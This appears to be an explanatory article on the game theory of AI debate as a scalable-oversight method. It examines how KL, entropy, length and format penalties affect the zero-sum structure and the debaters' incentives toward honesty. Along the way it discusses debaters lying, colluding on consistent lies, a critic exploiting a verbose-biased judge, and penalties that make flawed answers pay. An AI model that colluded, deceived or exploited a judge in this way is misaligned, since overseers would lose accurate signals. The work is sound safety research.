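# How KL, entropy, length and format penalties change the game played in AI debate

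## What is the debate game, and what gets added to its reward?

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of training AI systems to answer questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two copies of a model argue before a judge, the judge picks a winner, and training makes each copy better at winning. The hope is that the correct answer will be the easiest one to win with, because an able opponent can expose any mistake. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the proposal, and its argument that debate favors honesty draws on the mathematics of zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss.

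In practice, the reward usually includes more than the judge's verdict. Developers also penalize a model for drifting from its earlier way of writing, writing too much or breaking a required format. The two debaters' rewards then no longer add up to a fixed number, and it is not obvious how much of the original argument still applies.

### The debate game

In its simplest form the game has five steps:

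1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may coincide.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. Each debater maximises its own probability of winning.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first debater points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater makes a statement that the judge can assess and the opponent cannot answer. The judge never has to survey everything relevant to the choice, because the debaters pick out the one line of argument that decides it.

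The case for debate rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical matter, true in some settings and perhaps false in others. Where it holds, they hope that the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and that self-play can find a strategy close to the best one. In self-play, a model trains against copies of itself, as the Go program AlphaZero did.

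Complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, offers an analogy for how much debate could help a judge. A judge who can run only quick checks on a proposed answer can settle the problems in a class called NP. With a debate between perfect players, the same judge can settle the problems in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is much larger and that includes perfect play in any turn-limited board game. The result assumes perfect players and a judge who makes no mistakes, so it shows what debate could achieve at best.

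Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels. When two players instead took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, the honest player won 88.9% of the games. The players used tree search with full access to the judge, so this result approximates optimal play and doesn't show whether training would produce players that good.

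Debater 1's reward is A, its probability of winning, and debater 2's is 1 − A. The rewards sum to 1 whatever the debaters say, so the game is constant-sum. Subtracting ½ from each reward makes the sum zero without changing how either debater should play, so people also call such games zero-sum.

Many recent versions are asymmetric, with a proposer that gives a solution and a critic that attacks it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) give the proposer a reward of r, the fraction of the judge's votes it wins, and the critic a reward of 1 − r, so the reward has the same form. After training, only the proposer's first answer matters. In the blog post of the same name, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney and accept that it may lie, as long as the pressure leads the proposer to give correct answers.

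What a debater chooses, strictly speaking, is a policy. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, treat a model in just this way, as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. Call the two debaters' policies π₁ and π₂. If each debater writes one text without seeing the other's, and the judge prefers the first text with probability a(y₁, y₂), then

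A(π₁, π₂) = Σ π₁(y₁) π₂(y₂) a(y₁, y₂),

where the sum runs over all pairs of texts. In a longer debate a policy has to supply a distribution over replies for every transcript so far, but A is still an average of the judge's verdicts.

### What a constant total guarantees

A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium when neither debater can raise its own reward by changing its policy alone. Each policy is then a best response to the other. An invented example helps. Suppose each debater has three options, and the entries give A, the probability that debater 1 wins:

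| Debater 1 (rows), debater 2 (columns) | True answer, brief | True answer, detailed | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer, brief | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| True answer, detailed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| False answer | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

By giving the true answer in either style, debater 1 secures at least 0.5, since no entry in those rows is lower. By doing the same, debater 2 can hold debater 1 to 0.5. So the most that debater 1 can guarantee itself equals the least to which debater 2 can confine it. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two numbers meet in every finite two-player zero-sum game, provided that the players may randomise. The common number is the value of the game, or minimax value:

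v = max over π₁ of min over π₂ of A(π₁, π₂) = min over π₂ of max over π₁ of A(π₁, π₂).

The table has more than one equilibrium. Two of them are both debaters being brief and both being detailed. Combining debater 1's policy from one with debater 2's policy from the other gives another equilibrium with the same value, in which one debater is brief and the other is detailed. Equilibria of two-player zero-sum games are always interchangeable in this way, but those of other games need not be, as *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) notes. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, but they collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right.

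Exploitability is how far a policy's worst-case payoff falls below the value of the game, which is the payoff that equilibrium play guarantees. It is also how much an opponent can raise its win probability above its own equilibrium level by playing its best reply. A debater 1 that always gives the false answer wins with probability 0.2 against a detailed true answer, so its exploitability is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If it gives the false answer half the time and the brief true answer otherwise, its worst-case payoff rises to 0.35 and its exploitability falls to 0.15.

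The argument that debate favors honesty relies on debate being a two-player zero-sum game. If an honest policy is part of an equilibrium, it gets at least its share of the game's value against every opponent, including a clever liar it never met in training. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) gives this worst-case guarantee as the reason for computing equilibria in two-player zero-sum games, and calls the theoretical guarantee "less meaningful" in other games. Equilibria are also interchangeable, so a debater need not know which one its opponent is playing. And since the total reward is fixed, no equilibrium can give both debaters more than another does, so they have nothing to gain by colluding.

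Irving and colleagues reject a design in which both debaters earn a reward if both are honest, because the debaters could collude. The judge has no independent definition of honesty, so the two could agree on a consistent set of lies and both collect the reward. Brown-Cohen and Kenton write that, even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both AIs try as hard as they can to win.

Real training reaches equilibrium only approximately, if at all. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the proposal, OpenAI warned that no theory guarantees that self-play will reach optimal play. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on a model trained through debate, with a variant called prover-estimator debate in mind. The developer must first show that training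 has reached an approximate global equilibrium, and then that in any such equilibrium the system errs in at most a small fraction of cases. One check that Buhl and colleagues suggest, in effect a test of exploitability, is to hold the first debater fixed, train its opponent further and see whether the first debater's reward drops.

None of these theorems depends on which answers are true. In the table, honesty wins because the invented judge favours true answers over false ones, by 0.7 or 0.8. If those preferences were reversed, the false answer would become the equilibrium, with the same guarantees. An honest equilibrium therefore requires a judge good enough to make honesty the winning strategy.

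Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, uses a toy model to separate the judge's weaknesses from the debaters' motives. Each piece of evidence raises the judge's score for an answer by 1, or by 1 + λ if the answer is true, so a positive λ makes the truth easier to argue. With two debaters, two possible answers and enough rounds, both debaters state the truth when λ is positive and the falsehood when λ is negative, even if each would slightly prefer the judge to choose the other answer. The judge's weaknesses therefore determine the outcome in this model, although it assumes that a debater can always find evidence for either answer, which favors liars. Similarly, in the digit experiment, successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, the digits with which the classifier was easiest to fool. Preventing debaters from exploiting the judge remains an open problem,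 according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

### The four added terms

The KL penalty charges a debater for moving away from a fixed reference model, written ρ. Usually ρ is the model from which training started. It is named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions:

KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / ρ(y)].

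The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Suppose that on some question the reference model gives the true answer half the time and a false one half the time, while the trained debater gives the true answer 90% of the time. Then

KL = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

The penalty is τ times this number, where τ (β in most papers) sets how much win probability a debater gives up per nat. At τ = 0.1, the penalty in the example is about 0.037. Training code seldom computes the full sum. Instead, it subtracts τ log [π(y)/ρ(y)] from the reward for the text y that the model produced, as Ziegler and colleagues did, which gives the right penalty on average. For a single text, the penalty can be negative, slightly raising the reward, if the trained model has become less likely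 than the reference model to write it.

The divergence is larger for whole texts because it accumulates over tokens. Ziegler and colleagues set a target of 8 nats in one experiment with 24-token continuations. In a debate with τ = 0.1, the penalty for 8 nats would be 0.8, most of what a debater can win.

A reward model or an AI judge is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and a policy that strays far enough from such text will find outputs that score well by mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason reinforcement learning from human feedback typically includes a KL penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) instead stresses that the penalty stops the model from collapsing onto a narrow set of high-reward texts. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on it to keep the text coherent, since their human raters judged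 only style. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers most often use the instruction-tuned model as the reference model, though an earlier checkpoint of the same training run also works.

An entropy bonus rewards a debater for spreading its probability over many texts. Entropy is

H(π) = − Σ π(y) log π(y),

and the bonus is τ H(π). A policy that always writes the same text has zero entropy. An even split between two texts has log 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, and the 90/10 split above has about 0.325. Developers add the bonus to keep exploration alive, so that a debater does not settle on the first argument that happens to work and stop trying others.

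The gap between 0.693 and 0.325 is 0.368, the KL divergence from the example. That is no accident. When the reference model spreads its probability evenly, a KL penalty and an entropy bonus of the same strength differ only by a constant. For any other reference model,

KL(π, ρ) = − H(π) − Σ π(y) log ρ(y),

so a KL penalty is an entropy bonus plus a charge for writing text that the reference model finds unlikely.

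A length penalty is simpler. The debater loses c · max(0, ℓ(y) − L), where ℓ(y) is the number of words in the text y, L is the word limit, and c is the penalty for each word over the limit. Kenton and colleagues use this kind of penalty on critiques and rebuttals, with limits of 50, 100 or 150 words. Their judge was biased towards verbose text, and in preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every debate.

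A format penalty subtracts a fixed amount f from the reward when a text breaks a layout rule. These rules let software separate a debater's private reasoning from the part the judge reads, and locate the final answer. Kenton and colleagues use a harsher version. If a debater fails to produce its private reasoning in a valid format, it receives a reward of −1 in place of everything else it would have earned, including its share of the judge's votes.

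### The rewards after the additions

Leave aside that replacement rule and collect a debater's added terms into one expected net cost, P:

P = τ KL(π, ρ) − τ′ H(π) + c · (expected excess words) + f · (probability of a format error).

Here τ′ is the strength of the entropy bonus, which enters with a minus sign because it is a gain. A run that uses only some of the terms sets the other coefficients to zero. The two debaters now maximise

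R₁ = A − P₁ and R₂ = (1 − A) − P₂,

and the total is

R₁ + R₂ = 1 − P₁ − P₂.

The win probabilities cancel, as before, but the penalties do not. With the KL penalty alone, at τ = 0.1, the total is 1 if both debaters stay at the reference model, about 0.963 if one moves to the 90/10 policy from the example, and about 0.926 if both do. The debaters would share a larger total if both stayed closer to the reference model, whereas in the original game no joint change of policy could increase it. By the textbook definition this is a general-sum game, and von Neumann's theorem and the interchangeability of equilibria do not hold for all general-sum games.

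## Does a penalty on each debater's own reward really end the zero-sum structure?

A penalty on each debater's own reward does not really end the zero-sum structure, at least when both debaters commit to their texts at the same time. The rewards no longer add up to a constant, but neither debater can affect its opponent's penalty, so each still has the same best responses as in a certain zero-sum game, and most of the useful theorems still hold.

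Adding a constant to a debater's reward doesn't change its best strategy, which is why a constant-sum game can be treated as zero-sum. The same is true of adding any amount the debater cannot influence, even if that amount varies from debate to debate.

### Moving the penalties across

To keep the formulas short, write x for debater 1's policy and y for debater 2's. Give each debater its own reference model and penalty strength. With a KL penalty alone, the rewards are

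R₁ = A(x, y) − τ₁ KL(x, ρ₁)

R₂ = 1 − A(x, y) − τ₂ KL(y, ρ₂).

Now pay each debater a bonus equal to its opponent's penalty:

R₁* = R₁ + τ₂ KL(y, ρ₂)

R₂* = R₂ + τ₁ KL(x, ρ₁).

1. Hold y fixed. Debater 1's bonus is then a single number, the same for every x. If one policy beats another by 0.05 under R₁, it also does so under R₁*, so debater 1's best responses are unchanged.
2. Hold x fixed. The same reasoning applies to debater 2.
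3. With the same best responses, the two games have exactly the same equilibria.
4. Add the new rewards. Each penalty appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, the win probabilities cancel as before, and R₁* + R₂* = 1.

None of these steps requires τ₁ and τ₂ to be equal. Suppose both debaters move to the 90/10 policy from the earlier example, which has a divergence of 0.368 nats, with τ₁ = 0.1 and τ₂ = 0.3. Their penalties are 0.037 and 0.110, so the total reward falls to 0.853. The bonuses add back exactly 0.147, which returns the total to 1.

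A single function now describes the whole contest:

G(x, y) = A(x, y) − τ₁ KL(x, ρ₁) + τ₂ KL(y, ρ₂).

Debater 1 tries to make G large and debater 2 tries to make it small. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Wei and Chi, 2021) starts from the same kind of function, with an entropy bonus for each player instead of the KL penalties.

### A test for any added term

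The argument works for more than KL penalties. Suppose the total reward splits into a part that depends only on x and a part that depends only on y:

R₁ + R₂ = f(x) + g(y).

A zero-sum debate remains strategically zero-sum if the term added to each debater's reward is separable, meaning that it depends only on that debater's own policy. Call these terms f(x) for debater 1 and g(y) for debater 2, where x and y are their policies. Subtracting g(y) from debater 1's reward and f(x) from debater 2's makes the rewards sum to zero. It doesn't change either debater's best responses, because each subtracted term depends only on the opponent's policy. An entropy bonus, a penalty per excess word and a fixed deduction for a format error are all separable.

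If a total splits, then any two options for each debater give four totals that satisfy T₁₁ + T₂₂ = T₁₂ + T₂₁, where Tᵢⱼ is the total when the first debater picks option i and the second picks option j. One set of four totals that breaks this equation is therefore enough to show that the total does not split.

As stated, the test is slightly too strict. Doubling debater 2's reward would change none of its choices but could stop the sum from splitting. *Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games* (Heyman and Gupta, 2019) allows for this by requiring only that R₁ + γR₂ split for some positive weight γ. It builds on a theorem from *Strategically zero-sum games* (Moulin and Vial, 1978), which introduced the concept. Moulin and Vial treat two games as equivalent if, against every opponent strategy, each player ranks its own strategies, including randomised ones, in the same order in both games. They proved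 that two finite games are equivalent only when one can be turned into the other by multiplying each player's reward by a positive constant and adding terms that depend only on the opponent's strategy. So if a finite game fails the test for every γ, no zero-sum game reproduces the players' rankings. It could still share its best responses with a zero-sum game, since these depend only on the top of each ranking.

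A payoff table can't describe debate with a KL penalty, because the penalty on a mixture of two policies is not the average of their penalties. This matters for the converse but not for the proof above, which doesn't depend on the shape of the penalty. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2016) allows continuous strategy sets and defines the relevant class directly, as zero-sum games plus payoffs to each player that the player's own choice cannot affect. In one of its examples, players exert effort to win shares of a prize, and each player's effort is deducted from its own payoff. Penalised debate has the same form, with the judge's verdict as the prize and divergence from the reference model as the effort.

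Training only gets near an equilibrium, so near-equilibria matter too. Terms that depend only on the opponent's policy don't change what a player gains by switching policy, so a pair of policies within 0.01 of equilibrium without those terms is also within 0.01 with them. Pi, Heyman and Gupta (2019), in *Two Algorithms for Computing Exact and Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games*, prove this for a demanding definition of approximate equilibrium. They also show that if every payoff in a game is within 0.02 of the corresponding payoff in a strategically zero-sum game, neither player can gain more than 0.04 in the first game by switching away from an equilibrium of the second. Adding a small opponent-dependent term to a strategically zero-sum game therefore gives players at its equilibrium only a small incentive to switch.

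### What survives

The minimax theorem holds for G as well as A. Von Neumann's version covers payoffs that are linear in each policy, and later generalisations cover functions like G that are concave in x and convex in y. The penalised game therefore has a saddle point, a pair (x*, y*) at which debater 1 cannot raise G by changing x and debater 2 cannot lower it by changing y.

The KL penalty also improves on the original game by leaving only one equilibrium. Suppose there were two, with different policies x and x′ for debater 1. Equilibria of a zero-sum game are interchangeable, so x and x′ would both be best responses to the same debater 2 policy y. An even mixture of them would win as often against y as they do on average, but its KL penalty would be smaller than the average of theirs. The mixture would then score higher against y than x and x′ do, so neither could be a best response.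 The invented game with brief and detailed true answers, which had several equilibria, would have just one under a KL penalty on both debaters. Cen and colleagues note the same uniqueness for entropy bonuses of any positive strength. Length and format penalties can leave several equilibria when used alone, because a mixture's expected penalty is just the average of the penalties for the policies in it.

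Learning guarantees for the constant-sum game also carry over to the penalised game. A learner's regret is the gap between its total reward over many rounds and the total that the best single policy would have received against the same opponents. The opponent's penalties, added as a bonus, enter both totals and cancel, so a debater has the same regret under R₁ as under R₁*. In the constant-sum game, if both debaters' average regret shrinks to zero, their average policies approach the saddle point, so the same must be true in the penalised game. Cen and colleagues give an algorithm whose total regret in the entropy-regularised game grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, however the opponent plays. But it requires the exact payoff of every available option in each round, and nobody can compute that for a language model choosing among all possible texts.

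### The lost guarantee

In ordinary debate, an equilibrium policy is also the safest one: no other policy has a better worst case. Under penalties this is no longer true in general. At the saddle point, G(x*, y) is at least v for every y, where v is now the value of G. Moving debater 2's penalty to the other side gives

R₁(x*, y) ≥ v − τ₂ KL(y, ρ₂).

Debater 1's guaranteed reward thus falls as its opponent moves further from the reference model. With the earlier figures of 8 nats and τ = 0.1, it is 0.8 lower. The equilibrium policy relies on the opponent's penalty to deter such a move.

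A word charge shows the effect with simpler arithmetic. Suppose debater 1's argument has two weak steps, P and Q, and it has room to shore up only one. Debater 2 has room to attack only one. The entries are debater 1's probability of winning:

| | Debater 2 attacks P | Debater 2 attacks Q |
|---|---|---|
| Debater 1 defends P | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Debater 1 defends Q | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Without penalties, each debater picks P or Q with equal probability, and debater 1 is guaranteed to win half the time on average. Suppose that attacking Q takes more words and incurs a penalty of 0.3 for debater 2. In the new equilibrium, debater 1 defends P 75% of the time, so attacking either step earns debater 2 0.35 after penalties. Debater 2 still attacks each step half the time, so debater 1 still wins half its debates. But an opponent that ignores the length penalty can attack Q every time, which reduces debater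 1's win rate to 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. Defending each step half the time would have kept it at 0.5.

Such an opponent could be a person attacking the system after deployment, a debater trained later under a looser limit, or the further-trained opponent in the check that Buhl and colleagues suggest. If the penalty stays on during the extra training, the check measures distance from the penalised equilibrium. If the penalty is off, the check measures exploitability in the original debate, and even a perfectly trained debater could do badly.

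Adding a treasury to the game, a third player that makes no choices and collects the penalties, can help explain why some properties survive and others don't. The three rewards then always sum to one. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games* (Cai, Candogan and colleagues) studies multiplayer games of this type, in which every payoff comes from two-player interactions and all payoffs sum to zero. It shows that no-regret play leads to Nash equilibria, as in two-player zero-sum games. But a player's payoff can differ between equilibria, and an equilibrium strategy need not maximize the player's worst-case payoff.

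### A shared interest in the reference model

The debaters' total reward is still highest when both copy their reference models exactly. If both move away from those models and the judge keeps splitting its verdicts evenly, both incur a penalty and neither wins more often.

So penalised debate is not strictly competitive. In a strictly competitive game, any change that helps one player hurts the other. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou proved in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games* that when this condition covers randomised strategies, such games are zero-sum games with the payoffs rescaled and shifted by constants. "Strategically zero-sum" games are a broader category. Hwang and Rey-Bellet's examples include the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would be better off cooperating, but each does better by defecting.

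That example also shows why the shared interest has no effect in a single debate. Suppose both debaters are copying their reference models. For a small departure, the KL penalty grows with the square of the departure's size, while the gain in win probability grows in proportion to it. A debater that can gain anything by arguing differently will therefore depart at least slightly from its reference model. Mutual copying is an equilibrium only if neither debater can improve on its reference model's win rate.

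Because the debaters are copies of one model, they might coordinate through a cue that both can see. Moulin and Vial's main theorem limits what they could gain this way in a strategically zero-sum game. It concerns equilibria in which every option has some chance of being played. Strategically zero-sum games are exactly the games in which players cannot improve on such an equilibrium by using a signal to coordinate their choices. The theorem is about finite payoff tables, so it covers word and format penalties directly but not KL penalties.

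If the same two debaters met repeatedly and remembered earlier debates, each could hold back as long as the other did and punish any breach. Both could gain from such a truce in a penalised game, but not in a constant-sum one. This could happen in training only if the debaters carried information from one debate to the next and earned rewards that spanned several debates.

A more mundane danger is training that optimises the sum of the two debaters' rewards. The verdict then cancels out, leaving only the penalties, and the best policy is to copy the reference model and never learn to debate. Sharing one set of weights between the two roles does not by itself cause this. Kenton and colleagues train a single model in both roles, but each update uses samples of one turn, scored with the reward of the role that wrote it, and treats earlier turns as fixed context. The problem would arise if the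 training code credited every text with the combined reward.

### Rewarding the log of the judge's confidence

Some debate training uses the judge's stated confidence as the reward instead of a win or a loss. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, whose debaters write their speeches simultaneously, tried three ways of turning that confidence into a reward. If p is the judge's confidence in debater 1's side, the three give these totals:

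| Reward | Debater 1 | Debater 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | p | 1 − p | 1 |
| Logit (log odds) | log [p/(1 − p)] | log [(1 − p)/p] | 0 |
| Log confidence | log p | log (1 − p) | log [p(1 − p)] |

Raw confidence and the logit pass the test, but the log fails it. Suppose p is 0.5 when both debaters give the true answer or both give a false one, 0.7 when only debater 1 gives the true answer, and 0.3 when only debater 2 does. The total, log p + log (1 − p), is then log 0.25 ≈ −1.386 in each of the two matched cases and log 0.21 ≈ −1.561 in each of the two mismatched ones. The matched cases add up to −2.77 and the mismatched cases to −3.12, so the total doesn't split. Weighting one debater's reward by a positive γ doesn't help, because log p and log (1 − p) each miss the condition by the same amount in the same direction.

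When each debater's reward is the log of the judge's confidence in it, the game is strictly competitive only over definite outcomes. The log rises whenever confidence rises, so of any two such outcomes, the one debater 1 prefers is the one debater 2 likes less. Some definitions of a strictly competitive game ignore randomised choices, a version that Adler and colleagues dismiss as being of no interest. *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser, 2024), which extends the result of Adler and colleagues beyond finite games, points out that a game of pure opposition may stop being one once the players can randomise. This happens with log confidence. A guaranteed confidence of 0.5 and an even chance of 0.2 or 0.8 give the same average confidence, but the average log reward for both debaters is −0.69 in the first case and −0.92 in the second. Both are therefore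 better off if the judge stays undecided, which is not what a developer wants from a debate.

Language models nearly always randomise, so this can shift the equilibrium. As an example, we can drop the word charge from the table with steps P and Q, raise the top left entry from 0.8 to 0.9, and treat the entries as the judge's confidence. With raw confidence as the reward, debater 1 defends P 46% of the time in equilibrium and guarantees itself an average confidence of at least 0.52. With the log, it defends P 40% of the time and guarantees itself 0.48. With the logit, the figures are 44% and 0.51. The logit passes the test because it keeps the game zero-sum, but it still changes the payoffs enough to move the equilibrium. If the raw-confidence game has an equilibrium in which neither debater randomises, such as both giving a brief true answer, the log and logit preserve it because they rank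 non-random outcomes in the same order as raw confidence does.

### Replacing the reward after a format error

A fixed deduction for a format error is separable, but Kenton and colleagues instead replace the debater's whole reward with −1. Suppose debater 1 breaks the format and debater 2 does not. Debater 1 gets −1 and debater 2 gets 1 − a(y₁, y₂), so the total is −a(y₁, y₂). The verdict terms no longer cancel because the replacement removes debater 1's and leaves debater 2's. The total therefore depends on how the judge compares the two texts, and in general it does not split into a separate part for each debater.

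The failure is harmless here because no debater would choose to break the format. A valid text within the word limit earns at least 0 whatever the opponent writes, while an invalid one earns −1. Invalid texts are therefore strictly dominated, which means some other option is better whatever the opponent does. Deleting strictly dominated options never adds or removes a Nash equilibrium, and the remaining game passes the test. Kenton and colleagues also replace the reward with a negative one when the proposer doesn't give its final answer in the required form, and the same reasoning applies to that rule.

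The argument for deleting invalid texts depends on the size of the replacement reward. If that reward were 0 instead of −1, a debater that expected to lose and also incur a word penalty might do better by breaking the format on purpose. Not every valid text within the limit would then dominate the invalid ones, so the argument would fail.

With a KL penalty, every text that the reference model could write keeps some positive probability, including texts that break the format. The best response to a given opponent multiplies each text's reference probability by exp(reward/τ) and rescales the results to sum to one. If τ = 0.1 and an invalid text earns 1 less than a valid text within the word limit, the ratio of the invalid text's probability to the valid text's is about 22,000 times smaller than under the reference model. Early in training, a model may break the format far more often than this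 best response would, because it has not yet learned the rule. The opponent cannot make these errors more likely when both debaters write at once, but it might be able to when they take turns.

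## When does one debater's penalty depend on what the other says?

One debater's penalty depends on what the other says whenever the debaters take turns. A critic reads the proposer's solution before replying, and some solutions take more words to refute than others, or need a reply that the reference model would rarely write. The proposer can therefore raise or lower the critic's expected penalty by choosing a different solution. When the penalty is opponent-dependent in this way, the proof that penalised debate is strategically zero-sum does not apply, because it assumes each debater's penalty depends only on its own policy.

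### The critic's bill

Write x(s) for the probability that the proposer submits solution s, and y(c | s) for the probability that the critic answers s with critique c. The critic's expected KL penalty is

P₂ = τ Σ x(s) KL(y(· | s), ρ(· | s)),

where the sum runs over solutions. The proposer's policy x appears in the critic's penalty as a set of weights.

A small example shows that the total reward doesn't split into one term for the proposer's choice and another for the critic's. The proposer can submit S or T. One critic policy copies the reference model in reply to both. Another copies it in reply to S but moves from a 50/50 to a 90/10 choice of critiques in reply to T, which incurs a penalty of 0.037 at τ = 0.1. The total reward is 0.963 when the second critic meets T and 1 in the other three combinations. The total reward is separable only if the two diagonals of this 2×2 table have equal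 sums, but they sum to 1.963 and 2. Reweighting the critic's reward could make the total reward separable only if changes in the verdict happened to offset the penalty exactly.

The penalty on the proposer's solution is still separable, because the proposer writes the solution before the critic says anything. But the penalty on a rebuttal depends on the critique it answers. Kenton and colleagues penalize excess words only in critiques and rebuttals, so their length penalty applies to exactly the turns where it depends on what the opponent said.

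### Solving the two-turn game

With one solution and one critique, the game has an exact answer. Let a(s, c) be the probability that the proposer wins when the judge reads s and c. Once s is on the table, the critic chooses y to maximise

Σ y(c | s) [1 − a(s, c)] − τ KL(y, ρ).

Define a candidate reply policy

b(c | s) = ρ(c | s) exp([1 − a(s, c)]/τ) / Z(s),

where Z(s) is the sum of the numerators over all critiques. Taking logarithms gives 1 − a(s, c) = τ log [b(c | s)/ρ(c | s)] + τ log Z(s). Substituting this into the critic's objective turns it into

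τ log Z(s) − τ KL(y, b).

The first term doesn't depend on y, and the second is zero only when y equals b, so b is the critic's only best reply. It is the reference model's distribution over critiques, with probability shifted towards those that win.

Now step back to the proposer's turn, leaving aside any penalty of its own. Let A(s) be its chance of winning with s against b. In the game as trained, the proposer picks the solution with the highest A(s). In a version made zero-sum by crediting the proposer with the critic's penalty, it picks the solution with the highest

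A(s) + τ KL(b, ρ) = 1 − τ log Z(s).

Here the size of this credit depends on the solution, so the credit changes what the proposer wants to submit. When both debaters write at once, the recipient cannot influence the credit.

Suppose a flawed solution has one decisive objection, which the reference model would write 1% of the time. The proposer wins with probability 0.1 if the critic raises it and 0.9 otherwise. At τ = 0.2, the critic raises it 36% of the time, at a divergence of 0.99 nats and a penalty of about 0.20, and the flawed solution wins 62% of debates. Suppose the proposer can also submit a correct solution that wins 70% of debates whatever the critic writes. The critic then has no reason to deviate from the reference model, so it incurs no penalty. As trained, the proposer submits the correct solution because it wins more often. If the proposer were also credited with the critic's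 penalty, the flawed solution would be worth 0.81 and the proposer would switch to it.

### A word limit that protects a mistake

Length charges can have the same effect. Take these invented figures:

- A correct solution wins with probability 0.80, and the critic has no use for extra words against it.
- A flawed solution wins with probability 0.10 if the critic spends 250 words explaining the flaw, and 0.85 if the critic stays within a limit of 150.
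- Each word over the limit costs the critic λ.

Against the flawed solution, the critic's reward is 0.90 − 100λ for the long critique and 0.15 for the short one. The critic therefore writes the long critique when λ is below 0.0075 and the short one when λ is above it. With the short critique, the flawed solution wins 85% of the time, and the proposer prefers it to the correct one.

In the zero-sum version the proposer also receives the critic's 100λ. The flawed solution is then worth 0.10 + 100λ while the critic still writes at length, and this exceeds 0.80 once λ passes 0.007. The proposer now switches earlier:

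| Charge per excess word (λ) | Critic's reply to the flawed solution | Value of the flawed solution, as trained | Value of the flawed solution, zero-sum version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0050 | 250 words | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 0.0072 | 250 words | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| 0.0080 | 150 words | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The correct solution is worth 0.80 in every row. At λ = 0.0072, the zero-sum proposer submits a flawed solution that the critic refutes and the judge rejects nine times in ten, because the critic's length penalty makes up for the lost debates. So restoring the zero sum does not restore honesty, and in this example it makes honesty slightly more fragile.

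The credit could also have the opposite effect. If the critic needed unusual length to make a correct solution look wrong, the credit would compensate the proposer for facing that attack. The effect depends on whether correct or incorrect solutions require longer attacks, which may vary with the kind of question.

A hard word limit acts like a very high λ. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their limits keep the critic from explaining subtle errors in enough depth, even where more detail might help the judge. But setting λ = 0 doesn't necessarily favor honesty either, because a critic with 250 unpenalized words may use them to bluster against correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues imposed their limits to stop that kind of exploitation.

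### Two ways to repair the total

Theorists who study penalised games often credit each player's penalty to its opponent. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) does this for games with hidden information, such as poker, and led to a training method called R-NaD. Whenever a player moves, it loses τ times the log of the ratio between its own probability for that move and the reference policy's, and its opponent gains the same amount. If a critic is 20 times as likely as the reference model to write a certain critique, the log ratio is about 3.0, so at τ = 0.1 the critic loses 0.30 and the proposer gains 0.30. The sum of the two players' payoffs therefore stays constant after every move, whatever their policies.

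Cen and colleagues use the same technique in Markov games, where two players move through a series of states and act simultaneously in each. A debate fits this description if the state is the transcript so far. At every state, each player's entropy bonus is subtracted from the other's reward. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2022), in *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, write each player's entropy term as a function of both policies, because both affect which states the players reach.

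The game in these papers is therefore zero-sum partly because each debater receives a credit equal to the other's penalty, which ordinary debate training lacks. Kenton and colleagues subtract their length penalty only from the reward of the debater that wrote too much. Theorems about the game with the credit may not hold for Kenton and colleagues' game, and adding the credit just to make them hold could create bad incentives. For example, a proposer that received whatever the critic lost would gain reward by filling its solution with stray markup if that caused the critic to make a format error.

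Perolat and colleagues also give a second repair, which makes the penalty separable again. It divides each penalty by the probability that the opponent's moves lead to that point in the game. If the proposer submits solution s with probability x(s), the critic's penalty for its reply to s becomes τ/x(s) times the divergence. The critic pays this only when s comes up, so x(s) cancels and the expected penalty is

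τ Σ KL(y(· | s), ρ(· | s)),

which depends on the critic's policy alone. In effect, the critic pays for keeping a refutation ready, whether or not the proposer ever submits the solution it refutes.

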